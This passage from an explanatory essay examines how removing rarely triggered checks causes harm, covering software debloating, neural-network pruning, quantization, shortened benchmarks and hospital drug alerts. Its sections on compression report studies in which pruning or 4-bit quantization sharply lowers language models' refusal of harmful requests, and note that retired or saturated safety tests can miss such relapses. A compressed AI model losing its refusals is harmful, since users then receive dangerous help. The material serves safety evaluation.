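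In mkdir, for example, Cov deleted the code that reports a failure to create a directory. Bilal and colleagues explain that this code runs only when a request to the operating system fails, perhaps because the disk is faulty or has no room for new entries. They argue that writing more tests of the usual kind would not solve the problem, because no ordinary input causes such a failure and a tester would have to make the operating system fail on purpose. That is true of disk faults, but Qian and colleagues reached the same lines with a simpler test that named a directory that already existed.

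Other deletions changed what the programs did rather than what they reported. Parts of sort run at the same time as separate threads, and Blade removed the locks that prevent two threads from changing the same queue at once. Tests can pass without the locks because a collision depends on exact timing. In uniq, which removes repeated lines, Blade and CHISEL deleted the code that ends the program when the user supplies too many file names. Without that code, the same input sent the program into an endless loop.

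Ablating a check to learn what it does can also cause damage during the experiment. Every Unix directory contains an entry for itself and one for the directory above it, and rm, which deletes files, has code to skip both. Blade removed that code and ran the tests. The altered rm deleted the directory of basic system programs in the container where Blade was running, and the run crashed. This check is not rarely used, since it acts in every directory.

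The static tools avoided most of these failures but kept much more unneeded code. LMCAS and TRIMMER still deleted 48% and 37%, respectively, of the functions that the `date` program needed. Bilal and colleagues also cite Brown and colleagues' earlier comparison of ten tools, in which only 22% of attempts on complex programs succeeded.

### Security patches and code worth adding back

Many security patches are safety checks that act only on malicious or damaged input. Ordinary sample inputs do not trigger them, so a debloating tool may delete the patch and keep the code it protects. Qian and colleagues checked ten programs for this by examining 16 known vulnerabilities, some still present and others already fixed.

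CHISEL removed the code behind six vulnerabilities, and RAZOR removed the code behind four. But CHISEL also deleted the patches for three old vulnerabilities, two in bzip2 and one in grep, reopening them to attack. RAZOR deleted no patches. If all vulnerabilities count equally, the net improvement was three for CHISEL and four for RAZOR. Yet CHISEL looks like the better tool when judged by code size or by the number of gadgets removed, a common measure of security. Gadgets are short pieces of existing code that an attacker can chain together after taking control of a program. CHISEL removed 85% of them, and RAZOR removed 62%.

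RAZOR deletes less partly because it can add back code that did not run but seems related to code that did. It has four rules for this, each more generous than the one before:

1. Allow a branch that no sample run took if it leads to code the program is keeping anyway.
2. Add a detour that later rejoins the recorded path, provided it calls no functions.
3. Allow the detour to call functions within the program, and outside library functions that the sample runs also called.
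4. Allow it to call new library functions that do a similar job to ones that ran.

For example, if a program's sample runs compared the first few letters of two words, the fourth rule may also keep code that compares whole words. The rules use the program's structure as evidence, so they can keep a line that no sample run exercised.

RAZOR removes only a little less code when it follows rules for keeping some of what the tests never ran. Qian and colleagues used it to trim the Firefox browser based on 25 websites, then tested the result on 25 others. Without the rules, RAZOR removed 67.6% of the code, and the browser failed on 13 of the new sites. With the third rule, it removed 60.1%, and the browser failed on none. On a PDF reader, failures fell from 39 of 40 test files to zero, while the share of code removed fell only from 89.8% to 87.0%. When the team repeated the Firefox experiment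 with 20 other random divisions of the sites, the trimmed browser still failed on one or two sites in 14 of them.

Similarity to code that ran is a less reliable way to identify error handling, which often calls functions that normal operation never uses. Bilal and colleagues found that RAZOR's version of mkdir had lost the error handling around its request to the operating system. RAZOR's fault handler limits the harm by stopping a program that reaches deleted code, so the program doesn't continue in an unknown state. *Large Language Models-Aided Program Debloating* (2025) proposes supplementing the sample runs with extra tests written from the program's documentation, and having a language model assess the security consequences of each proposed deletion.

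### How pruning scores the weights of a neural network

A neural network consists of weights, numbers by which it multiplies the signals passing through it, and has no separate lines of code for error handling. A large language model has billions of weights. Pruning sets many of them to zero or removes whole groups of them, so that the network needs less memory and computation.

The simplest score is the size of the weight. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, contrast it with a score called SNIP, which multiplies each weight by the rate at which the network's training error changes with it. A third kind of score measures activity. Wanda, a common method for language models, feeds the network a sample of text, known as calibration text, and calculates

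score = |w| × √(x₁² + x₂² + … + x_N²)

where w is the weight and x₁ to x_N are the signals that reach it over the N words or word fragments of the text. Suppose the signal has size v in a fraction q of these places and is zero elsewhere. The score is then |w| × v × √(qN). A weight that is active in one place out of a thousand scores about 22 times lower than an equally large weight that is active half the time. Real signals are seldom exactly zero, so the gap is usually smaller.

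If the signal never appears in the calibration text, the score is zero no matter how large the weight is. A signal that occurs once in a million positions has a 90% chance of being absent from a text of 100,000 positions.

In *Securing LLMs in the Wild*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that pruning also removes the parts of a language model that make it refuse dangerous requests. Safety is a tiny part of what a model learns in training compared with producing fluent text, so in their account pruning treats the pathways behind refusals as redundant. This assumes that refusals depend on a small number of specialised pathways. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests that assumption on a model that handles both images and text. At 50% sparsity, meaning that half of the weights are removed, the refusal rate was 32.5% after pruning the 30 components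 that seemed most important for refusal and 32.6% after pruning random components. Refusal in that model appears to be spread over many parts, which makes it harder to delete by accident but also harder to protect by exempting a few weights from pruning.

### Rare classes in pruned networks

Research on what pruned networks lose goes back to 2019, when Sara Hooker and colleagues studied image classifiers. They found that pruning largely preserved overall accuracy, and that most of the loss was concentrated in a small set of classes and unusual images. Later work has tested how general this pattern is and what causes it.

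Khalid and colleagues pruned networks that diagnose chest X-rays and skin lesions. In the X-ray data, the most common label had 44,625 training images and the rarest had 88. They tested four pruning methods on two network designs, removing up to 95% of the weights. As pruning increased, performance generally fell earlier and further on diagnoses with fewer training images, whichever method they used. Moderate pruning did limited harm with the three methods that score weights, and SNIP sometimes improved the results for individual diagnoses.

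The fourth method removed weights at random, without importance scores, and performance still tended to drop more on the rarer diagnoses. Low scores therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Khalid and colleagues suggest, though they did not test this directly, that a network learns several overlapping ways to recognise a common disease but only a few for a rare one, so almost any damage is more likely to destroy its ability to recognise the rare one.

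A poor pruning procedure can also be to blame. In *Input-Layer Starvation*, Biswas (2026) studied a small network that classifies internet traffic as harmless or as one of 33 kinds of attack. Removing 80% of the weights in every layer, followed by brief retraining, reduced its accuracy from 71% to 55%. Its macro-F1, an average that counts every class equally, fell from 0.54 to 0.27, and performance fell substantially on 17 of the 34 classes.

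Most of that damage was avoidable. Pruning left only 38 of the first layer's 192 weights, which cut off nearly half of the layer's filters from the input. When Biswas left this layer intact and pruned the others as before, macro-F1 fell by only 0.013 and performance worsened on two classes. This kept 154 extra weights in a network of almost 30,000. Applying a single size threshold to the whole network worked about as well, because the first layer's weights were relatively large.

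Measuring only whether the network could tell attacks from harmless traffic could have hidden the failure entirely. On that task, the badly pruned network scored slightly higher than the original (an F1 of 0.972 against 0.969). It missed fewer attacks but often named the wrong kind. It also flagged 82% of harmless traffic, up from 32%, but harmless traffic carried little weight in the F1 score.

Removing part of what a model processes does not always hurt the cases it handles worst. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) evaluates methods that discard half of the pieces into which a model divides an image and leave its weights intact. It measures accuracy on the group of images the model handles worst, averaged over eight data sets. Of six standard methods, two improved this accuracy slightly, three reduced it by no more than about 7%, and one, which uses text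 to choose the pieces, reduced it by 37%.

### Refusals after ordinary compression

Language models refuse few requests in normal use, so a test of general ability is weak evidence of whether a compressed model still refuses the right ones. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, measured refusals directly in four small models. They removed between an eighth and a quarter of each model's blocks, the large processing stages that text passes through in sequence. The models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe requests before pruning and 29% to 51% afterwards.

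However, pruning also damaged abilities that people use far more often than refusal. All four models kept at most 7% of their scores in mathematics and in calling software functions correctly. With scores adjusted for lucky guesses, safety was on average among the less damaged of the six abilities tested. The results therefore show that refusals are fragile under heavy pruning, but not that pruning removes them first because they are rare.

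A short period of retraining on a mixture that included safety examples brought the safety score back to between 96% and 104% of its original level. That score is the average of the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, so it can stay nearly the same even when both rates change a lot. One model originally refused 97% of unsafe requests and 51% of harmless ones. After retraining on a different mixture, without dedicated safety examples, it refused 50% of unsafe requests and 6% of harmless ones, but its score fell only from about 73% to 72%.

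Quantization, the other common way to compress a model, keeps every weight but stores it less precisely, often in 4 bits instead of 16. Engineers often approve a quantized model, like a pruned one, based on its average test score. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites an earlier finding that between 5% and 13.6% of a model's answers switched between right and wrong under quantization while overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

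*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and storage format. In nine of them, text quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of those nine were among the 11 combinations that used AWQ or GPTQ, two 4-bit methods that rely on calibration data. It is unknown whether a lack of harmful requests in that data caused the loss. Formats that keep at least five bits per weight changed the refusal rate by less than three points.

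Quantization can also make a model less likely to produce harmful content. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested three small models. In its 4-bit version, one became more likely to produce harmful content. Another became less likely to, but it also refused more harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The third showed no significant change. No 8-bit version differed significantly from its original. Random errors as large as the real rounding errors had almost no effect on average, so the direction of the change depended on the particular pattern of rounding. This helps to explain why earlier audits disagreed, and why neither the number of bits nor a general quality score can replace testing the refusals of each compressed copy. *Silent Alarm* (2026) similarly cites evidence that moderate 4-bit compression sometimes preserves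 or improves a model's trustworthiness.

Pruning can itself make a model safer if the score used to choose weights measures their effect on safety. The method in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) searches for weights that contribute to unsafe answers and stops after removing about 3% of all weights. In two larger models, the share of unsafe answers fell from 24.2% to 4.3% and from 15.8% to 3.8%, while general usefulness stayed about the same. Removing 3% in a single pass made a model much less useful, so the gain depended on a careful search.

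### Choosing the calibration text

When a score depends on calibration text, the choice of text affects what survives pruning. In *Think Before You Prune* (2025), which tested models trained to reason step by step, calibrating on mathematical reasoning preserved more mathematical ability than calibrating on general text, but the pruned model did worse on a test covering several sciences. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) concludes that no single kind of text preserves every ability. Its method therefore selects calibration text for each ability, ranging from predictable to surprising, and fixes the ranges before pruning.

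Adding more text of the same kind should not help much. Wanda's scores all grow with the square root of the text's length, so a longer text leaves their ranking unchanged unless the shorter one missed a rare signal entirely. *NIRVANA* (2025), which tested a different pruning method, also found that more examples did not necessarily lead to better decisions.

Changing the mixture has more effect. If a signal appears in one place out of a thousand in ordinary text, raising its share to one in ten multiplies its score by ten, while the scores of signals from the remaining text fall by only about 5%. An engineer could protect refusals this way by including far more harmful requests than a model normally receives.

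A robotics experiment offers slight support for weighting calibration towards critical moments. *Don't Run with Scissors* (2025) compared two calibration sets for pruning a model that controls a robot arm. The pruned robot's success rate was 31.2% with 15,000 recorded states and 33.4% with only 3,500 states from around the moment when the gripper first closes, a difference small enough to be chance.

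Dhoka and colleagues scored each block by how much it changes the signals passing through it, averaged over the text of 126 examples. Only 21 of these were safety examples, and some of those were harmless requests, so a block that acted only on harmful requests would have been active in less than a sixth of the examples.

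## Dropping tests that almost never fail

The tests used to guide this kind of trimming can themselves be pruned. Software teams rerun suites of regression tests after each change to check whether it broke anything. AI developers use benchmarks, sets of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring method. Both tend to grow over time. Noemmer and Haas (2020) point out that when a test suite takes too long to run, developers find faults late in development or even after release. Trimming can therefore make software safer as well as cheaper, but the tests that look easiest to cut are the ones that always pass.

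### Ranking systems and guarding against a relapse

Let p be a test's pass rate, the share of versions or models that pass it. As with yes/no features, the results have variance p(1−p), which is about 250 times smaller at p = 0.999 than at p = 0.5. The chance that two randomly chosen versions or models get different results is twice the variance, so it falls from 50% at p = 0.5 to 0.2% at p = 0.999.

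Counting pairs of systems leads to the same conclusion. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, gave twelve language models 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. A question that k of the models answer correctly separates k(12−k) of the 66 possible pairs. That is 36 pairs when six models are right, 11 when eleven are right, and none when all twelve are. All twelve models got the same result on 148 of the questions, so deleting those questions would not change the order of the models.

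That is a good reason to delete them if the only purpose is to rank models. But a test can also guard against a relapse by showing whether the next version can still do what earlier versions did. Its value then depends on how likely a relapse is, how much harm it would do, and whether anything else would reveal it in time. Variance reflects only how often the test fails, so a test that catches one disastrous fault in 1,000 versions has the same variance as one that catches one spelling mistake in 1,000.

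Past results don't help much either. If each version passes with probability p = 0.999, there is about a 90% chance that 100 versions in a row will pass. The fake attack that the payments firm could send through Rule B is a test of this kind. The test should pass every time, and the firm needs to know if it ever fails.

### Microsoft's cost model

A better approach is to compare what a test costs with what it saves. Herzig, Greiler and colleagues (2015), in *The Art of Testing Less without Sacrificing Quality*, designed a system called THEO that does this before each scheduled test run at Microsoft. It uses two formulas:

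cost of running = machine cost + P(false alarm) × cost of an inspection

cost of skipping = P(defect) × cost per engineer-hour × hours of delay × engineers affected

The two probabilities are the share of past runs in which the test raised a false alarm and the share in which it found a real defect. THEO calculates them separately for each setting, such as a type of processor or a branch (a separate copy of the code that a team works on before merging it). Microsoft's cost figures were $0.03 per minute of machine time, $9.60 per inspection, and $4.20 per affected engineer per hour of delay. THEO skips the test if running it would cost more than skipping it.

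Suppose a test takes ten minutes and raises a false alarm in 4% of runs. Each run then costs about $0.68. Missing a defect that affects 100 engineers for 24 hours would cost $10,080, so the test is worth running if it finds such a defect at least once in about 15,000 runs. Under the model, a test that rarely finds anything can still be worth keeping.

The weak point is the estimate of P(defect), which is zero for a test that has never found a defect in a given setting. Skipping that test then appears to carry no risk. THEO can start skipping a test after 50 runs, but a test that finds a defect once in 1,000 runs on average has a 95% chance of finding none in its first 50.

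Herzig and colleagues simulated the effect of THEO on more than 37 million past test runs from Windows, Office and the business software Dynamics.

| | Windows | Office | Dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period simulated | about 11 months | about 3 months | about 12 months |
| Test runs skipped | 40.6% | 34.9% | 50.4% |
| False-alarm inspections avoided | 33.0% | 21.1% | 32.5% |
| Defects found later than before | 0.2% | 8.7% | 13.4% |
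| Extra cost of those defects | $12,000 | $75,000 | $310,000 |
| Net saving | $1.62 million | $106,000 | $2.05 million |

These defects escaped at least one test run, but a later run should catch them before release, because THEO may skip a test only if the same test will still run on the same code change. For Office, that meant running every test at least every third day. In the Windows simulation, 71% of the delayed defects were found on the next branch, and none reached the main version of the code. The simulation assumed that a test that had caught a defect once would catch it again.

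The model does not assign a separate cost to severe defects. Herzig and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict a defect's severity before it occurs, and that any defect that breaks these tests and halts work on a branch is severe. The second argument is reasonable for the cost of engineers' lost time, which they measure, but it does not cover harm to customers. The model can ignore that harm only because every test still runs before release. A team that used the same formulas to delete tests permanently would have to add harm to customers to the cost of skipping a test.

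### Faults that reduced test suites miss

Test-suite reduction leaves tests out of all future runs. A common method keeps enough tests to execute every line of code that the full suite executes and drops the rest as redundant. In *Evaluating Test-Suite Reduction in Real Software Evolution*, Shi, Gyori and colleagues (2018) studied how this would have worked in 32 open-source Java projects, using 1,478 failed builds (unsuccessful attempts to assemble and test the software).

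The reduced suites kept 52% of the tests on average. On the usual measure, which is how many small, deliberately planted faults a suite catches, they missed only 2.7% of the faults that the full suites caught. They did much worse on real failures. Of the builds in which at least one of the older tests failed, 21% to 26% would have passed, depending on the algorithm, because the reduction had removed every failing test.

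Other builds would still have failed, but with fewer failing tests to help locate the causes. If every failing test reveals a separate fault, the reduced suites missed at least one fault in 45% to 52% of builds. That assumption is pessimistic, since several tests can fail for the same reason. In one build, nine tests failed and the reduced suite contained only one of them, but all nine had the same cause, and a one-line change fixed them.

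Choosing tests by their ability to detect artificial faults worked better. With those suites, which kept 61% of the tests, 10% to 13% of the failed builds would have passed. Across all the methods and ways of counting, the share of builds with a missed fault ranged from 9.5% to 52.2%. Neither the size of the reduced suite nor its score on artificial faults predicted this share well.

Line coverage is a poor guide to redundancy partly because a test with an extreme value can execute the same lines as a test with an ordinary one. A test of the Ariane guidance software with Ariane 5's faster trajectory would have run the same unprotected conversion as a test with Ariane 4's. A tool that compared only line coverage could have removed the Ariane 5 test as a duplicate.

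There is still a strong case for reduction. Shi and colleagues found that, on average, only about 20% of the tests in the original suites later failed. A developer who knew which tests would fail could drop the other 80% without missing any of the faults, but nobody knows this in advance.

These studies also count faults without weighting them by severity. *Temporal Modeling of Change History for Black-Box Test Suite Minimization* (2026) measures the share of faulty versions for which a reduced suite keeps at least one test that reveals the fault. By this measure, a fault that misplaces a menu counts as much as one that deletes a customer's files.

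### How shortened benchmarks choose their questions

AI developers shorten benchmarks because running them on large models is expensive. In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) review 119 papers on the subject and report that for several widely used benchmarks, fewer than 20% of the questions can give almost the same results as the full set. *Scales++* (2025) predicted full scores on one leaderboard from 0.25% of its questions, with an average error of 3.2%.

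The simplest method is to choose questions at random. Other methods group questions by topic or by the skills they require, and take a few from each group. Many methods use the answers of earlier models. If the same models tend to answer a set of questions correctly, one of those questions can represent the whole set. Adaptive methods choose each new question based on how the model answered the previous ones.

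Several adaptive methods use item response theory, a statistical approach from educational testing. In a common version, the information that a question provides about a model's ability is

information = a² × p(1−p)

where p is the chance that a model of that ability answers correctly, and a is how steeply this chance rises with ability. A procedure that always picks the most informative question will therefore avoid questions that the model is almost certain to get right. *DatBench* (2026) selects questions that strong models consistently answer correctly and weak models consistently miss. A question that every model gets right cannot meet this condition.

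Ling and colleagues suggest that new versions of established benchmarks should leave out "overly easy, or weakly discriminating items", along with flawed and redundant ones. This makes sense for a leaderboard meant to compare strong models, but it is riskier if the benchmark contains the only test of a rare but dangerous failure.

The usual way to validate a shortened benchmark would not reveal the loss of rarely failed tests. *Beyond Scores and Rankings* (2026) notes that researchers judge many shortening methods mainly by how well they reproduce overall results, and that the methods generally ignore predefined groups of abilities. Suppose ten questions out of 10,000 test whether a model refuses to help with a serious crime. A model that fails all ten loses only 0.1 percentage points from its overall score, far less than the average error in the *Scales++* example. Some adaptive methods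 described by Ling and colleagues do better because they direct more tests towards uncertain groups or rare failures.

### Retiring saturated safety tests

Developers call a test saturated when nearly all current models score close to the maximum. OpenAI's tests for disallowed content, such as hateful material or illicit advice, are an example. In the 2025 system card for its o3 model, a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI noted that recent models did very well on the standard set and that it also used a harder one. A few months later, the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) described the standard set as "relatively saturated". OpenAI said the set no longer gave a useful signal of incremental changes, and that it planned to publish a new, harder set instead.

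OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) divides its tests for disallowed content into challenging prompts and representative prompts. OpenAI says it made the newer, challenging set difficult on purpose, again citing the saturation of the standard tests. Anthropic (2026) also added harder tests of its safeguards for Claude Opus 4.6.

A harder test can reveal problems that an easy one misses. On the new set, one of the GPT-5 models did significantly worse than its predecessor in the categories of threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI's researchers read the sexual exploitation answers and judged the violations to be of low severity, which the score alone could not show.

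But OpenAI's stated reason concerns only how well the standard set measures small improvements, and even a saturated test can detect a large drop. An easy set of harmful requests would probably have revealed the steep falls in refusals that Kadadekar found in some compressed models. OpenAI announced only that it would stop publishing the standard set, so it may still run the set internally. If so, OpenAI can still detect a relapse on those questions, but outsiders no longer can.

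Tests of dangerous abilities are different, because a high score is the warning sign. An autonomy test, for example, measures how much a model can do without human help. Once models complete every task, the test can no longer show that their abilities remain below a dangerous level. In *Claude Opus 5*, a July 2026 commentary, the blogger thezvi complained that Anthropic's autonomy tests were "fully saturated" and that the company was relying on impressions instead. A saturated test has lost much of its value as a safeguard, and developers need a harder one.

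### Testing easy questions for consistency

Easy questions can still separate the best models if the score requires consistent answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. Every model answered every question six times.

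On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Their calculated chance of answering a whole family correctly four times over, which requires 16 correct answers, averaged 85.8%.

If every answer had the same independent chance of being wrong, a model with 97% accuracy would have only about a 61% chance of getting all 16 answers right. The models did better because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and the rest came from questions that it got right only some of the time.

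Requiring consistency also makes the test better at ranking models. The variance rises from about 0.03 at a pass rate of 97% to about 0.12 at 85.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be correct.

The results also show the risk of treating similar questions as duplicates. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 wrong answers, and the other three questions together for 11. Anyone who shortened the benchmark by keeping one of the four at random would have a 75% chance of dropping that variant.

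However, the benchmark does not measure how often models fail in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and they applied a similar rule to the variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so the results are weak evidence about refusals. Individual human testers also made mistakes, answering 90.8% of the originals correctly, and the researchers did not test them for consistency.

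The selection rule also makes the benchmark less useful for detecting regressions, because it excludes questions that every model in the selection panel answered correctly every time. A developer would need to keep some of those questions and ask them repeatedly to check whether a new model had lost an ability that its predecessors shared.

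## Drug alerts and patient alarms judged by how often staff override them

Hospitals often judge drug alerts by how staff respond to them. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, software checks the order against the patient's other drugs, allergies, age and kidney function. If it finds a possible problem, a warning interrupts the doctor, who can usually cancel the order or dismiss the warning. The override rate is the share of alerts that staff dismiss.

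If the override rate is used as an importance score, an alert seems less valuable the more often staff dismiss it. Drug Topics (2026), a trade publication for pharmacists, reports calls for health systems to find the alerts that staff override most often and start refining them. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. Many of these alerts concern drug interactions, in which one drug changes the effect of another or adds to its dangers. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that staff at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts, and notes that such rates have stayed high for 20 years.

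A check on a rare harm would have a high override rate even if staff never made a mistake. At the payments firm, a perfect reviewer would dismiss 67% of Rule A's alerts and 99.75% of Rule B's, the shares that are false alarms. The override rate would then be 100% minus the precision, so judging checks by it penalises those for rare failures just as judging them by precision does. Real staff also dismiss some alerts they should have heeded, and each of those mistakes makes the alert look less useful.

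### What an override can mean

A doctor who overrides an alert about two drugs may be wrong, or may be right because the drugs are safe for that patient. The doctor may also prescribe both drugs but order extra blood tests because of the warning. The alert has then served its purpose, even though it is logged as dismissed.

In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied overridden drug interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. They picked the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates and examined eight alerts that each had overridden, 496 in total. They judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. The other 158 included drug combinations that could cause seizures, heart problems or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

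Prescribers most often justified an override by saying they would monitor the patient as recommended. The researchers checked the medical records for 121 overrides that had this reason and were otherwise appropriate, and found that the prescriber had ordered the recommended test in 43 of them. An override rate counts all 121 the same way. Prescribers might have ordered some of those 43 tests without an alert, so even the medical records don't show how much the alerts contributed.

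The reasons staff select on screen for overriding alerts are also weak evidence. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, studied a large hospital in Birmingham, Alabama, where the most common reason was "Interaction noted, will take precautions". Doctors there said informally that they often expect the alert and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default.

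### When experts review the overrides

Expert reviews show that the override rate is a poor measure of whether staff were right to override an alert. An outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, included in Poly and colleagues' review, covered several types of alert. The last column below is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that the experts judged inappropriate.

| Type of alert | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate | Mistaken overrides per 100 alerts |
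|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% | 6 |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69 |
| Patient's age | 79.0% | 39% | 48 |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% | 53 |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% | 5 |

Staff overrode the allergy, kidney and age alerts about equally often, so a hospital that pruned by override rate would treat all three as equally dispensable. But the experts thought staff were nearly always right to override the allergy alerts and nearly always wrong to override the kidney alerts.

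However, the experts' verdicts depend heavily on their criteria. Reviewers within a study usually agreed, but across the studies that Poly and colleagues collected, the share of interaction overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. Nanji's figure was 12% and Slight and colleagues' was 68.2%, though both come from the same three years and apparently from the same alert system. For kidney alerts, the other studies' figures range from 27% to 87.5%. It would be unwise to delete or keep an alert based on one panel's percentage.

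Injuries to patients are firmer evidence, but only five of the 23 studies looked for them. All five found more adverse drug events (injuries caused by medicines) after inappropriate overrides. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, describes a review of more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care. Most of the overrides were appropriate. The reviewers identified seven adverse drug events, which were more likely after an inappropriate override.

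In *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017) found no adverse events after 43 overrides of alerts about "contraindicated" combinations, meaning drugs that doctors should not normally give together. This is only partly reassuring, because zero adverse events in 43 overrides is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

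### Asking staff which alerts to switch off

A hospital could instead ask the people who receive the alerts, as van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008) did in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*. In one month, staff at the hospital they studied, which used the Dutch national drug database, overrode 1,963 interaction alerts of 86 kinds. Of these, 24 kinds accounted for 72% of the overrides, so switching those off would have removed most of the burden.

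The researchers showed the 24 alerts to 18 physicians and six pharmacists and asked whether the hospital could safely switch each one off everywhere. Most wanted to switch some alerts off, but at most 13 of the 24 respondents (54%) agreed on any one alert.

Part of the disagreement came from differences between departments. An alert about drugs that raise potassium adds little on a ward that measures every patient's potassium daily, but it may be the main safeguard on a ward that does not. Respondents also differed in how much they knew about the drugs. A common argument for switching an alert off was that its content was well known, but the consultant who says so may know it when a doctor who started last week does not. Van der Sijs and her co-authors questioned several of the reasons on safety grounds.

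The more often staff had overridden an alert, the more respondents wanted it turned off. This could reflect good judgement about useless alerts or annoyance with frequent ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) cites a finding that the number of providers who thought an alert could safely be turned off was unrelated to its official severity, which favours annoyance as the explanation.

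Ranking alerts by their number of overrides, as the Dutch team did, is less likely to single out rare alerts for removal than ranking them by override rate. An alert that fires twice a year cannot accumulate many overrides, so it never reaches the top of the list. Removing it would also spare staff few interruptions, since the 62 kinds of alert outside the top 24 together produced only 28% of the interaction overrides. If the hospital ranked alerts by override rate, a rare alert that was dismissed both times it fired would be at the top of the list for removal.

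### Removing a whole class of alerts

Until January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center, a 400-bed hospital in Baltimore, showed alerts for drug interactions that its database rated "intermediate" or "severe." It then dropped the intermediate alerts, mainly to make staff accept more of the rest. The hospital expected this to eliminate about three quarters of all interaction alerts.

*The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* compares the five months before the change with the five months after it. When several alerts appeared on one screen, it was impossible to know which one had led a doctor to cancel an order, so the acceptance figures below cover only orders that set off a single alert.

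| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Orders with at least one alert | 25.6% | 16.0% |
| Interaction alerts | 19,217 | 4,461 |
| Interaction alerts accepted | 398 (2.1%) | 175 (3.9%) |
| Drug-allergy alerts accepted | 21.4% | 17.9% |
| Duplicate-drug alerts accepted | 7.7% | 7.7% |

The acceptance rate for interaction alerts nearly doubled, but this doesn't prove that staff became more attentive, because the earlier figure covers both intermediate and severe alerts and the later one covers only severe alerts. Suppose about 4,461 of the earlier alerts were severe, and staff already accepted 3.9% of those and 1.5% of the intermediate ones. The average would then have been the observed 2.1%, and the rate could have risen without any change in behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that comparing only severe alerts might have shown no difference.

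The other types of alert are a better test of whether a lighter load improves attention, because the hospital did not change them. Acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts stayed the same, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell, which the researchers had not expected. (The comparison is imperfect, since some of these alerts had previously shared a screen with an intermediate interaction alert and so did not count as single.)

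Staff cancelled 223 fewer orders in response to a lone interaction alert. The study measured alerts and acceptance but not harm, so nobody knows whether any of those orders would have injured a patient. It also could not show whether a doctor who cancelled an order entered it again.

### The case for removing alerts

The main argument for removal is alarm fatigue, and many doctors recognise it in themselves. Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) surveyed prescribers at a Japanese university hospital for *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*. Of 150 prescribers, 81% thought there were too many alerts, and 55% sometimes dismissed them without checking their content. Yet 76% found alerts useful, and 39% said that one had prevented a critical error. Only a quarter of the hospital's physicians and dentists responded, and those with strong feelings about alerts may have been more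 likely to respond.

The Birmingham hospital is an extreme case. In 2023 its prescribers received 101,492 drug-allergy alerts, about 11 for each patient involved, and overrode 98.9% of them. They overrode 98.5% even when the patient's recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, such as anaphylaxis. Masud and colleagues suggest that dismissing alerts may have become automatic. If so, the override rate of a serious alert depends partly on how many trivial alerts prescribers also receive, and is weak evidence about the serious alert itself.

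Many alerts also seem to prevent very little. Medical Xpress' *The boy who cried wolf* (2015) reports on a study of opioid alerts in an emergency department. Of 4,581 patients, 14 had an adverse drug event, eight of them from opioids. The alerts could not have prevented any of the 14. Staff overrode 96.3% of the opioid alerts.

Those 14 events happened while the alerts were running, so they exclude any injuries the alerts prevented. The researchers did credit the alerts with preventing some events, with 123 unnecessary alerts for each one prevented. If dismissing an alert takes 15 seconds, that is about half an hour of staff time per injury prevented, which many hospitals would gladly accept. The researchers worried most about the loss of staff attention, which is harder to estimate.

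Controlled studies give more support to the critics. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies with 43,413 patients. Alerts changed what doctors prescribed but did not significantly reduce the adverse interactions they were meant to prevent. The best estimate was a 14% reduction in the odds, with a margin of error from a 44% reduction to a 34% increase.

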